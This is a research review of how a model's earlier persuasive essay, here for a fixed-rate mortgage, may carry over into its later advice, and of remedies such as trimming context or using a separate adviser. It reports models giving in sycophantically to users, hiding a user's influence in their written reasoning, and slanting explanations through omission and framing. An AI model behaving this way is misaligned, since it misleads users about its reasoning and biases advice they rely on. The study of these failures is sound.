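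When a model did follow the user's suggestion, its reasoning often obscured this. On factual questions, the reasoning usually supported a different answer, or none, and the conclusion abruptly switched to the user's. On questions of opinion, the reasoning typically listed the advantages of the user's option and left out its drawbacks. This one-sided reasoning is harder for a reader to catch than an inconsistency because it looks coherent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts omission as a form of sycophancy, along with expressing more confidence than the evidence warrants to match the user's. After a persuasive essay, sycophancy would be particularly hard to spot, because a model influenced only by the essay's text might produce the same one-sided list.

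The reasoning doesn't reliably mention the user's influence either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models followed hints about what the user wanted to hear 45.5% of the time and acknowledged those hints only 43.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues tracked the internal preference for the user's option in three open models as they reasoned, and found that it grew in some cases and faded in others. When it faded and the model reached an independent answer, the written reasoning rarely mentioned rejecting the user's suggestion. A user asking about a mortgage therefore can't conclude that their apparent wishes had no effect just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention them.

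### What happens if the user voices doubt

Sycophancy and commitment to an earlier argument usually push the advice in the same direction, since the user who asked for the essay seems to favour its side. They push in opposite directions if the user later voices doubt. Suppose the essay argues for a fixed rate and the user replies, "I'm not convinced a fixed rate is right for me. Which should I take?" A sycophantic model should drop the fixed rate, because the user now seems to want something else, while a model committed to what it wrote should still recommend it.

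The comparison needs a fresh context in which the user voices the same doubt, because doubt alone may make the model recommend the fixed rate less often, even without an essay. The invented figures below show how often the model would recommend the fixed rate under each of the two explanations.

| | Fresh context | After the essay, if sycophancy causes carryover | After the essay, if commitment does |
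|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt voiced | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Doubt voiced | 45% | 45% | 60% |

If the model is only telling the user what they seem to want, the carryover from arguing one side disappears once the user expresses doubt, because the model takes its cue from the doubt instead of the original request. The carryover stays at 15 points if the model is only sticking to the side it argued. A real model would probably show a carryover between zero and 15 points.

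Neither outcome would be conclusive alone. If the carryover persists after the user expresses doubt, the text effect could be responsible, since the six paragraphs are still in the context. The researcher would have to repeat the test with the same essay attributed to someone else. If the model backs down, it may be giving too much weight to contrary advice, as Gemma did with a fictitious adviser. To check, the researcher could attribute the doubt to a third party, such as the user's brother-in-law, while the user expresses no opinion. If the model backs down just as much, it is probably not trying to please the user.

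The model may also be right to change its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when models can't finish their reasoning, caving in to pushback and correcting a mistake look like a single tendency to change the answer. When models have enough room to reason, the two can be told apart, and correction becomes the larger effect. The test should therefore allow full-length replies and include users whose circumstances clearly favour one loan, so the researcher can tell whether doubt makes the advice better or worse.

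A more direct approach would vary only who wants the essay, but no published study seems to do this. *SyPS* (2026) has a similar design, which keeps the user's situation fixed and adds a line that makes the user sound confident, hesitant or eager for approval. One experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) varies only who is said to hold a view. Either design would be easy to adapt to a commissioned essay.

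In part of their debate study, Carro and colleagues described the judge to models before they chose which side to argue. The models abandoned their usual stance significantly more often when the judge leaned the other way. They had been instructed to convince the judge, so the switching may reflect tactics more than a tendency to please. It does show that a model can fit its position to its audience before it starts arguing.

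Sycophancy probably doesn't explain all of the carryover, because GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted in the direction of its essays even though the cover story gave no hint of the researchers' own views. It isn't known how much further the ratings would have shifted if the user had seemed to admire Putin.

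## Whether the shift reaches advice and explanation, and how long it lasts

A shift in ratings like the one after the Putin essays changes a recommendation only when the choice is close. Suppose a user expects to move in three years, and a model rates the fixed-rate loan 5 out of ten and the adjustable-rate loan 8. If writing an essay for the fixed-rate loan raises that loan's score to 6, the model still recommends the adjustable one. If the scores had started at 7 and 7.5, the same one-point shift would have reversed the recommendation.

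A role-play study found a similar gap between what a model says and what it chooses. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated stories, had six models play the characters, and interviewed the characters at intervals. At 3,846 decisions, they also generated the action the model would have taken without the character's persona (its assigned traits, relationships and goals). The interview answers fitted the personas throughout, with averages between 87 and 96 out of 100. But the personas changed how forcefully the characters acted in fewer than one in five decisions, mostly because the model's default action already suited the persona. A character's interview score didn't predict how much its persona changed its choices. The scale for force has only five levels, from giving way to crossing a line, so it misses changes within a level. Still, a model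 may talk like an advocate for the fixed rate without making the choices an advocate would.

### Tilt without a stated opinion

Advice can also favor one side while the stated opinion stays neutral. In Geng and colleagues' debates, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed more of its decisions than of its stated views. This can happen even more easily in an explanation. A model can write that either loan may be a good choice, then give the fixed-rate loan four paragraphs and the adjustable-rate loan one.

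*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the political version of this *covert political bias*. The model takes no side openly but treats comparable subjects differently, for instance by adding caveats to only one side or holding its claims to a stricter standard. The paper lists 38 such techniques in seven categories. Some are so slight that a reader could hardly object to any one of them. For example, "The payments are predictable, though the rate starts higher" and "The rate starts higher, though the payments are predictable" contain the same facts, but the second sounds more favourable to the fixed rate.

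*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) summarises the communication scholar Robert Entman's framing theory, which predates language models and holds that a message influences people through what it makes prominent as well as through the facts it asserts. In the mortgage conversation, the user might follow the essay with "Now explain the two kinds of loan to me neutrally." The explanation could still lean towards the fixed rate in at least five ways.

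| Form of tilt | Example after an essay for the fixed rate | What a rater can record |
|---|---|---|
| Points included | The explanation leaves out the caps that limit how far many adjustable rates can rise | Which points from a list drawn up in advance appear |
| Order | The fixed rate comes first and sets the standard for comparison | Which loan comes first, and which has the last word |
| Space | Predictable payments get a paragraph, a lower starting rate gets a clause | Words spent on the advantages of each loan |
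| Hedging | A fixed rate "protects you", an adjustable one "may save some people money" | Share of hedged claims in favour of each loan |
| Default | "Start with a fixed rate unless you have a reason not to" | Which loan, if any, needs a special reason |

Omission is the hardest of these for a user to notice, because every sentence in the explanation can be true. Raters can miss it too, so the list of points has to be written before anyone reads the explanations, perhaps by a mortgage adviser who hasn't seen the essays.

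### Scoring an explanation

Testing an explanation for bias requires comparing explanations of the same two loans, for the same user, after an essay for the fixed rate, after an essay against it and in a fresh context. Unequal space alone doesn't show bias, because one loan may need more explaining, and most writers may describe the fixed rate first because it is simpler. Suppose the fixed rate gets 52% of the words about advantages in a fresh context, 63% after the essay for it and 45% after the essay against it (all invented). Calculated in the same way as for recommendations, the tilt due to the side argued is 9 points, and writing about mortgages at all accounts for another 2.

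*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of persuasive techniques in models' everyday replies, ranks framing as the second most common, even in fresh contexts. The frequency of framing rose by 18.4 percentage points when the researchers told the models to be persuasive. A requested persuasive essay is therefore likely to add more framing than usual to the context, though the audit doesn't show whether later explanations also use more of it.

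The comparison should also keep the street-trees control, in which the earlier text is about an unrelated subject. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) reports that a neutral earlier message from the user changed the measured bias of all eight models tested. Bias rose by 0.019 to 0.086 on the study's scale in seven models and fell by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rise in Llama 3.1 8B was about a quarter of the bias it had shown with no earlier message.

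Raters shouldn't know which essay came before an explanation, so the researcher has to shuffle the explanations and remove the rest of the conversation, along with any phrase such as "as I argued above". Raters could then score each explanation on the five measures. A simpler test is to show each rater two explanations for the same user, one written after each essay, and ask which one favours the fixed rate. If the essays made no difference, raters would pick the explanation that followed the essay for the fixed rate about half the time. With 200 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so 60% would be good evidence of tilt. This test can detect kinds of tilt that the five measures miss, but the measures show where the tilt is.

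Phan and colleagues gave models the same kind of request about paired political subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had another model judge the replies. One score measures how evenly a model frames the two subjects and another measures how helpful each reply is, so a model that fills both replies with caveats does well on the first but badly on the second. In the mortgage test, a model that always answered "both have pros and cons, so speak to an adviser" would show no carryover but would be useless.

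| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |

The low framing scores suggest that models often treat comparable subjects unevenly, but the scores depend on two debatable choices. GPT-5.5 judged all the replies, including its own, although Phan and colleagues say that other judges ranked the models in the same order. The pairing is also fair only if both subjects deserve the same treatment, which a historian might dispute for some pairs of presidents. The mortgage test doesn't need that assumption because the subject stays the same and only the earlier essay changes.

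Phan and colleagues tested single requests, many of which asked for a one-sided reply. No published study seems to have had a model write a one-sided essay and then scored its neutral explanation for omission, order or emphasis. It is therefore unknown whether writing the essay would bias the explanation in these ways, though the shift in GPT-4o's ratings gives some reason to expect it.

### How long an assigned role lasts

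If carryover comes partly from the model still acting as an advocate, it should fade as that role fades. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each character's description stayed at the top of the conversation, with an instruction never to break character. In some conversations the user interviewed the character ("Where did you grow up?"), and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon.

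The researchers cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, added test questions there, and compared the answers with those the same model gave when it had no character to play. This let them measure the effect of length without generating a new long conversation for every question. They also had another model rate how well each reply in the conversations fitted the character.

The roles faded much sooner when the user wanted ordinary help than in the interviews. Replies to requests for help fitted the character significantly less well from about round 7 and never recovered, whereas in the interviews the drop became significant only in the final rounds. The models' personality scores and refusals drifted towards those of the same model with no character, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%. Larger models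 kept to their roles better but also drifted.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the character's description. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between interviews and ordinary tasks remained when they compared conversations with the same amount of text. The user's questions evidently matter too, since interview questions keep prompting the model to play the character, while a request for a recipe doesn't. That may also be why the personas in Zhang and colleagues' stories showed no typical decline, since each scene required the model to play the character and the software supplied the persona at every action.

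A request for advice is an ordinary task, so the role of advocate should fade quickly. The role should also be weaker from the start, because the mortgage user asked for one essay, which the model has already written, whereas the models playing Gaston were told to stay in character throughout.

### The default assistant

The state to which models return has a measurable counterpart in their internal activity. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activity of three open-weight models as they answered the same questions normally and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activity in each condition and subtracted one average from the other:

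v = (average activity as the normal assistant) − (average activity across the roles)

A later reply's position is how far its activity, h, lies along this direction, measured by h · v. A high value means the model is close to its default assistant state.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their default state when helping with coding and writing, but drifted from it when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Among writing tasks, editing kept the models near the default, but requests to write in a particular author's voice could move them away from it. A sober essay arguing for a fixed-rate mortgage resembles the work of a consultant, a role close to the default. The model may therefore never leave its default state while writing the essay, in which case a return to that state can't remove any carryover.

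The model also seems to return to its default state quickly. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position. The evidence is indirect, because they didn't test how much the previous position adds once the latest message is known. Successive messages also tend to share a topic, so a message about grief may predict a reply's position partly because the last five messages were also about grief.

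In another experiment, they gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Because nobody had told the model to drop the role, this may show only that the role was still affecting its replies, not that the effect outlasts the role. A test of carryover would need a first task that is clearly over before the second request.

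### When the role lapses and the text remains

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a case in which an agent stopped playing its role although the conversation was intact. The agent, named Paul and running on Claude Opus 4.5, chatted with its user and also received automatic check-ins. In February 2026, after a run of check-ins, the user said hello and the agent answered as if Paul were somebody else. The software had sent Paul's description only at the start of the session, so on later turns the model received the conversation, including what it had written as Paul, but not the description.

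Fraile Navarro recreated the conditions for the fault in 40 sessions with between one and 15 check-ins, and the agent failed in 37 of them. It typically treated Paul as a third party or didn't recognise that the user was talking to it. One check-in was usually enough to cause the failure, so adding more didn't make it more likely. The agent never failed in 20 sessions where the software sent the description every time, and restoring the description brought Paul back in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

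Earlier text could sometimes keep the role going. When the exchange just before the description disappeared was with a person and full of Paul's character, the agent never treated Paul as someone else in 20 sessions. However, a conversation could look normal even when the role had been lost. Some sessions appeared to recover after the user corrected the agent, but when asked "who am I talking to right now?", the agent answered as Paul in only 1 of these 18 sessions, compared with 17 of 17 where the description had been present throughout.

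Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes an identity that is *represented* in the context from one that the model *enacts*. The mortgage essay can likewise remain in the context after the model has stopped acting as an advocate. If carryover depends on the role, it should end when the role does. The text effect depends only on the essay's six paragraphs, which stay in the context until the conversation grows too long for the model to read in full. The study can't show how strong that remaining effect is, because it tested which name the agent answered to, not whether Paul's opinions still influenced its answers. It also covers only one model in one piece of software.

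A small test suggests the same split between manner and content. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) reports that after ten intervening turns, an 8-billion-parameter model still showed a planted preference in all ten runs, while a persona's stylistic habit fell from nine runs to one. The planted preferences were more like standing instructions than an argumentative essay, so they probably last longer than the bias from arguing one side would.

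### One turn later and twenty turns later

The text effect should be near its strongest one turn after the essay, since the essay is the most recent reply and makes up nearly all of the context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that models' final answers usually stayed very similar to the previous reply, whether that reply was good or misleading. But those final answers were new attempts at the same task, whereas the user's question about which loan to take is a different task. On Lu and colleagues' account, that question alone should bring back the default assistant. If so, little of the carryover one turn later comes from a lingering role.

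After twenty turns, the role should no longer affect the model's answers, but predictions differ on how much the text of the essay still would. Suppose the essay is 600 words long and each of the next twenty turns is 300. The essay is then 9% of the conversation. If its effect were proportional to its share of the text, a carryover of 15 points would shrink to between 1 and 2. If models give old text as much weight as new text, the carryover would still be 15 points.

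The closest evidence suggests that the shift lasts, at least as its author interprets it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. The models judged each item either in a fresh context or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, most of which had gone the same way. Five earlier judgements shifted the verdict as much as fifty did. In a 50-turn conversation, five one-sided turns had the same effect whether they were at the start, at the end or spread throughout, so distance didn't seem to weaken it.

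However, it isn't clear that the verdicts moved towards the earlier ones. Temkit says they did, but by the paper's own formula, a history of mostly "no" made "no" about 11 points *less* common. In a follow-up on code with two of the models, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of history. In the main experiment, an evenly split history also shifted the verdicts by about 10 points. If most of the shift comes from having any history, moving the one-sided turns around would make no difference, and the result wouldn't show how long the influence of a one-sided argument lasts.

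The content of the twenty turns probably matters more than their number. Requests for recipes don't bring the argument up again, but if the user asks for a household budget, the model may assume the fixed payments that its essay praised, and each later reply then builds on that budget. The essay's influence could therefore grow, and could last even after ChatGPT has cut the essay from what the model reads.

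A study of decay would need to separate these two routes. Let C(k) be the carryover when k turns come between the essay and the request for advice. If the researcher scripts those turns identically after every essay, C(k) measures only the essay's direct effect. If the model writes its own replies, C(k) also includes the essay's indirect effect through those replies. The study should test both unrelated turns and turns about the house purchase, and it should score explanations as well as recommendations.

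Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the decay of carryover is almost unmeasured. The study would need many runs. With 1,000 runs per condition, the margin of error on the difference between two values of C(k) is about 6 points, so a drop in carryover from 15 points to 7.5 would be barely detectable.

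## Ways to separate the advocate from the adviser

A remedy for carryover can change what the user asks or what is in the model's context. Changing the question is easier but leaves the essay in the context. The table lists six remedies, roughly from weakest to strongest. For each, it gives the effect the remedy should have on the three possible causes of carryover, based on what is still in the context when the model gives its advice.

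| Remedy | Text effect | Authorship effect | Sycophancy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to disregard the essay | Remains | Remains | Weaker at best | One sentence |
| Have it argue the other side too | Partly offset | Partly offset | Weaker | A second essay |
| Ask for a third-person assessment | Remains | Remains, unless the essay also appears as someone else's | Weaker | Possibly less response to good reasons |
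| Cut the essay from the context | Gone | Gone | Remains, because the request is still there | The user can't refer back to the essay |
| Ask in a fresh context | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the new question hints at a preference | The user has to repeat the facts |
| Use a separate adviser that sees only the facts | Gone | Gone | Gone, unless the facts come with a hint | Extra software and model calls |

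### Telling the model to disregard the essay

A user who writes "Ignore the essay and tell me which mortgage suits me" makes clear that they now want advice, which should help if the model would otherwise keep arguing. But the essay stays in the context and may still influence the advice. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore the essays it had written about Putin, and its ratings of him still shifted toward the positions it had argued.

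*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a more careful instruction, which also fell short. The tasks came from Laban and Hayashi's experiments, in which the user reveals a problem piece by piece. Before the assistant answered, a second model, the analyser, wrote a clean statement of what the user wanted. In one version, the analyser read the whole conversation and was told to rely on the user's own requirements and treat anything the assistant had added as a hypothesis. In the other, the software removed the assistant's replies before the analyser read the conversation.

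The assistant solved 40% of the maths problems with the instruction and 80% with the replies removed. The corresponding figures were 13% and 40% for the coding problems, and 31% and 54% for the database problems. Each figure comes from only about 7 to 13 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but removing the replies worked better on all three tasks.

### Having it argue the other side too

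The user could ask for an equally persuasive case for the adjustable rate before asking for advice. The second case brings up considerations the first essay left out, and a user who asks for both seems less committed to either. In Prasad and Nguyen's study, debaters' confidence rose less when they were told to consider why they might lose, though they weren't giving advice.

Two essays cancel out only if they are equally strong. In the invented figures used earlier, the essay for the fixed rate raised recommendations from 55% to 70%, and the essay against it lowered them to 45%. Suppose the two shifts add up on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a fixed-rate recommendation after both essays are then

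0.20 + 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.45

which corresponds to 61%, still 6 points above the fresh-context figure. The order of the essays may matter as well, since the second one sits right before the question.

Giving both sides equal space can also mislead when one has a stronger case. A user who will sell the house in three years gains little from six paragraphs on stable payments over several decades, even if the model writes as much on the other side.

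### Asking for a third-person assessment

The user could also ask about somebody else, for example, "A buyer expects to move in three years. Which mortgage should they take?" The model should then be less likely to give an answer that pleases the user, though the essay is still in its context.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested a similar change of perspective in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each pair contained one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models judged whether each reply would change the poster's view, first as the poster and then as an outside observer.

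All eight models became harder to persuade as observers. The largest shift was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster and about 20% as an observer, when the correct share was 50%. It was no more accurate as an observer, with errors in 46.8% of cases compared with 45.6% as the poster, because it rejected more good arguments as well as more weak ones.

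Chen and colleagues suggest that a model gives in more easily when an argument addresses it directly. But the observer predicted whether somebody else would change their mind and gave no advice of its own. A model could reasonably predict that people on the internet seldom change their minds, even if it found the argument just as strong. Acceptance also fell more for replies that used logical argument (about 24 to 26 points) than for the rest (14 to 20), so a third-person question might make an adviser less responsive to good reasons.

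In tests like these, stubbornness can look like good judgement. SYCON Bench, a test of 500 five-turn conversations from *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), measures how soon and how often a model abandons its stance when a user pushes back. In the debate part, the user repeats the same disagreement without ever giving a reason. *FIGS* (2026) objects that a model that resists empty pressure and one that ignores valid reasons would both get credit for not changing sides. A test of third-person mortgage advice would also need to check that the advice still changes when the buyer's circumstances do.

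Another approach is to attribute the essay to a different author. Attributing Gemma's first answer to another model removed Gemma's bias towards that answer, so doing the same with an essay might remove the effect of having written it.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) provides further evidence that such labels matter. Luo and Laban simulated conversations between two models, one playing a client with an assigned personality and the other responding to the client. Their software stored who had said what in a neutral form, then labelled each message "self" or "partner" depending on which model was about to speak. This reduced the drift in the client's personality compared with an ordinary transcript, and human checkers found that it eliminated cases where one model began to mirror the other.

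However, Luo and Laban measured personality, not opinions, and their labels were true, whereas telling a model that somebody else wrote its essay would be false. An application could truthfully say that "a user commissioned the following text to argue for a fixed rate" and leave out who wrote it. The text effect would remain, but the note would explain why the essay is one-sided.

### Cutting or summarising the essay

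Researchers have studied removing earlier replies mainly as a remedy for *context pollution*, in which errors, assumptions or style from earlier in a conversation degrade later replies. For example, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked the model to use t-SNE instead. The model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the UMAP code. The bug disappeared when the earlier reply was removed from the context.

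That example comes from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), which used 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds. From the second turn on, four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answered each turn once with the full history and once with each of four shorter versions of it. GPT-5 compared the replies for quality and for how well they stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked a sample of 80 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 92.5% of them.

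The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with less history, meaning the shorter version won at least as often as the full one or slightly less often.

| What the model read besides the current question | Comparable quality | Comparable focus |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
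| The user's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries did best overall and shortened the typical reply by about a quarter. With the full history, models sometimes answered the previous question again. In one conversation about a method for training neural networks, a model listed eight points, only two of which addressed the user's latest question. With summaries, it answered that question directly.

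Keeping only the latest exchange would not help the mortgage user, because that exchange is the essay. A summary might help if it records that the essay was one-sided, as in "The assistant wrote a persuasive case for a fixed rate at the user's request." A summary such as "A fixed rate offers predictable payments and peace of mind" would keep the essay's conclusion but omit that the user had asked the assistant to argue for it.

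How much worse a model answers without seeing its earlier replies depends on the question. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user's messages after the first one, and 36.4% were new requests that could be answered on their own. Another 30.5% followed up on a reply with concrete feedback, and 33.1% followed up without any. When the models saw only the user's messages, they did about as well as with the full history on new requests but worse on follow-ups, where GPT-5.2 won only about 30% of the comparisons. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote "the second one is not working", which a model can't understand without the list.

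A good answer to "So which mortgage should I take?" needs the user's income and plans, even though the question looks like a new request. If the user mentioned these earlier, giving the model all the user's messages but not the essay keeps details that it would miss if it saw only the latest question.

In the main test, the earlier replies came from the chatbots the users had originally talked to. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies as the history, removing those replies often did no harm, and it improved the results for two of the smaller models. This might be because the models had written the replies themselves, but smaller models also write worse replies, which would be less useful to any model that read them.

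### How often earlier replies do harm

Huang and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for context pollution. It flagged 14.3% of the replies and 39.3% of the conversations. The most common form (39 cases) was *intent override*, in which the model sticks to the task or assumptions of an earlier reply when the user has asked for something else. An example would be a model that keeps arguing for the fixed rate after the user has asked for advice.

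To test whether length alone caused the effect, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or random code. All 96 flagged cases in the three main categories disappeared, which rules out length as the main cause. The column about street trees would be a similar control in a test of carryover. But the replacement removed both the content and the model's own wording, so this test can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of having written it. In one of the new replies, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it had not written the filler. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model can treat text as its own merely because it is labelled that way.

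*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* expresses the harm as an inequality:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

On average, the model is less likely to be right when it can see its own earlier replies. In a test with 107 database problems, accuracy was 56.1% with the full conversation and 69.2% without those replies.

The inequality holds only when the user's messages contain everything the task needs. In simulated support calls to a telephone company, the assistant ran diagnostic checks, and the results appeared only in its own turns. Three models solved 68% to 79% of these cases with the full history. Without their earlier turns, they solved none, because they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

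The researchers proposed a method, AC3, to avoid this trade-off. The analyser first works out the task from the user's messages alone, then compares the assistant's work with it. In the version called Reset, the software replaces the conversation with a statement of the task and whatever work the analyser judged correct. Accuracy on the database problems rose to 75.7%, but no version of AC3 beat the full history on the support calls. In one test, Reset kept only 5 of 66 passages from the assistant's replies, none of them useful, so its gains come from restating the task and not from careful editing.

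In the same experiments, a model told to summarise the database conversations faithfully scored between 47.7% and 53.3%, no better than the full history. Unless it was explicitly told to look for errors, it did not point out a mistake by the assistant in any of 340 summaries. A faithful summary therefore tends to preserve the assistant's mistakes, and a faithful summary of a persuasive essay would likewise be persuasive. The single sentences that Huang and colleagues used may leave out enough detail to avoid some of the assistant's mistakes.

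For the mortgage conversation, the corresponding quantity is a difference in recommendations:

p(fixed | U, A) − p(fixed | U)

This captures the text and authorship effects but not sycophancy, because U still contains the request for the essay. If the causes simply add up, cutting the essay would remove 12 of the 15 points in the earlier invented breakdown and leave the 3 that came from the user's apparent wishes. AC3 would have the same weakness, because it treats the user's messages as the true statement of what they want, and one of them asks for the case for a fixed rate.

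### Editing the conversation

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes a prototype, built on Google's Gemini 2.5, that lets users cut material from a conversation themselves. A user can switch to an editing mode and write an instruction such as "Remove the discussion about the economic impact of climate change." The model rewrites the whole conversation accordingly, and later replies draw only on the new version.

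Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried three kinds of correction in this prototype and in an ordinary chat. They found the edited conversations cleaner and clearer, and they were less inclined to start again in a new chat. In the sample conversations Barry and Hines analysed, editing cut the average length from 8 turns to 4. Barry and Hines did not test whether the model's later answers improved.

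The mortgage user could ask such a system to remove the essay and the request for it. This would keep the facts the user had given and address all three causes. But the model reads the essay while it rewrites the conversation, so the essay's slant could survive in the new version.

ChatGPT and Claude already offer something close to this. A user can edit an earlier message, which starts a new branch of the conversation from that point. If the user replaces the request for the essay with "Which mortgage should I take?", the new branch should contain everything before the request, but not the request or the essay.

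This work on cutting, summarising and editing measures the accuracy, quality or style of replies, or users' satisfaction with the process, but never which side an answer favours. A mortgage recommendation could be clear, accurate and on topic, and still favour the fixed rate because of the earlier essay.

### Asking in a fresh context

Asking for advice in a fresh context removes all carryover from the earlier essay, provided the user asks the same question with the same facts whichever side they had the model argue.

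Even in a new conversation, the user's wording can carry over the bias. For example, "Is there any reason not to take a fixed rate?" treats the fixed rate as the default and suggests which answer the user wants. The user may also forget to repeat relevant facts.

Memory features can also bring the essay into a new conversation. Barry and Hines describe the transcript as the only memory in most chat systems, but ChatGPT can also carry information between conversations. It might bring up the essay itself or a conclusion drawn from it, such as "the user prefers fixed-rate mortgages". The conclusion could do more harm, because nothing in it shows that it came from a commissioned essay. Someone who wants a fresh context would need to switch memory off or delete the entry first.

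### Using a separate adviser

An application could separate the two roles automatically by having one model write the essay and another give the advice. The adviser could be a second copy of the same model, because what it reads matters more than which model it is. A different model might not share the first one's general preferences, such as a preference for fixed rates, but those preferences aren't carryover from the essay.

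An adviser isn't fully separate from the advocate if it reads the advocate's work. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested the effect of letting the analyser see the assistant's replies while working out the task. The table shows the share of problems the assistant then solved.

| What the analyser read to work out the task | Maths | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
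| No analyser | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| The user's messages only | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The assistant's replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |

In maths and coding, using an analyser that had seen the assistant's replies gave worse results than using no analyser. The researchers conclude that context pollution is "contagious". They ran each test only once, on about 20 problems per task that the assistant had often failed before, so the exact figures are unreliable. The pattern is still a good reason to keep the essay away from the adviser and from any model that prepares the adviser's information.

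Letting the advocate and the adviser discuss the question could be worse still. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models debating common-sense questions in groups were usually least sycophantic in the first round and became less willing to defend correct answers as the debate went on. An application that lets the two models talk should record the adviser's recommendation before they start.

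### What to tell the adviser

Suppose the user wants to borrow $300,000 over 30 years. The fixed rate is 6.5%. The adjustable rate is 5.5% for the first five years and can rise to at most 7.5% at its first adjustment. The user expects to move in three years, could afford payments of up to $2,200 a month and has said that they lie awake over money. (All of these details are invented.)

| From the conversation | Tell the adviser? | Reason |
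|---|---|---|
| Income, savings and largest affordable payment | Yes | They determine how much risk the household can bear |
| Term, rates, fees and caps for both loans | Yes | The adviser needs the same facts about each |
| Expected move in three years | Yes | It limits how long the user is exposed to rate rises |
| "I lie awake over money" | Yes, in the user's own words | It is evidence of their tolerance for risk |
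| The request for a fixed-rate essay | No | It adds little once the adviser knows the facts above |
| The essay, or a summary of it | No | Either can bring back the tilt |

With these facts, the adviser can calculate monthly payments of about $1,896 at the fixed rate and $1,703 at the adjustable rate. Over three years, the adjustable loan costs about $6,900 less in payments. If the user stays longer and the rate jumps to 7.5% after five years, the payment rises to about $2,050, more than the fixed payment but still within their limit. Later adjustments could raise it further. A good adviser might recommend the adjustable rate if the move is fairly certain, or the fixed rate if it isn't and the user is seriously worried about money. Someone arguing for the fixed rate could leave out the planned move.

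Facts that the model found on the web while writing the essay need more care, because it gathered them for one side. The application should either leave them out or have the adviser run its own search for both loans.

Ideally, the user gives these facts on a short form before the model writes the essay. Then no model has to extract them from a conversation that contains the essay, where the essay could bias the extraction. Filling in the form early also helps because the essay may persuade the user. Someone who has just read six paragraphs about peace of mind might report a lower tolerance for risk than they would have an hour before, and even a fully separate adviser would then receive biased information.

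### When the user wants the essay assessed

Sometimes the user wants to know whether the essay is right, for example whether its argument holds up in their own case. An adviser that has never read the essay can't answer that, so strict separation would make the system useless for such questions.

The application can have the adviser recommend a loan from the facts alone before it sees the essay. The adviser then receives the essay, with a note that a user commissioned it to argue for the fixed rate, and identifies which claims are true, which apply to this user and what the essay leaves out. If the adviser changes its recommendation, it should name the fact or argument that led to the change. The user can then judge whether the essay contained a good point the adviser had missed, such as a fee for switching loans later.

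The note should not present the essay as the adviser's own work, because *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests that this could make the adviser more lenient. The text effect can still influence the assessment, but the user can compare the assessment with the first recommendation. However, the adviser may stick to its first answer, as Gemma did with the latitudes of cities. A second adviser that reads the essay without seeing the first recommendation would avoid this, but it would require another call.

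### The case against separation

Users notice the drawbacks of separation immediately, whereas carryover is hard to see. A fresh adviser has no record that the user has already ruled out one lender or found an earlier explanation confusing. In longer projects, such as planning a house purchase, much of the useful work may exist only in the assistant's replies. The support calls are an extreme example of what can go wrong when a model loses that work.

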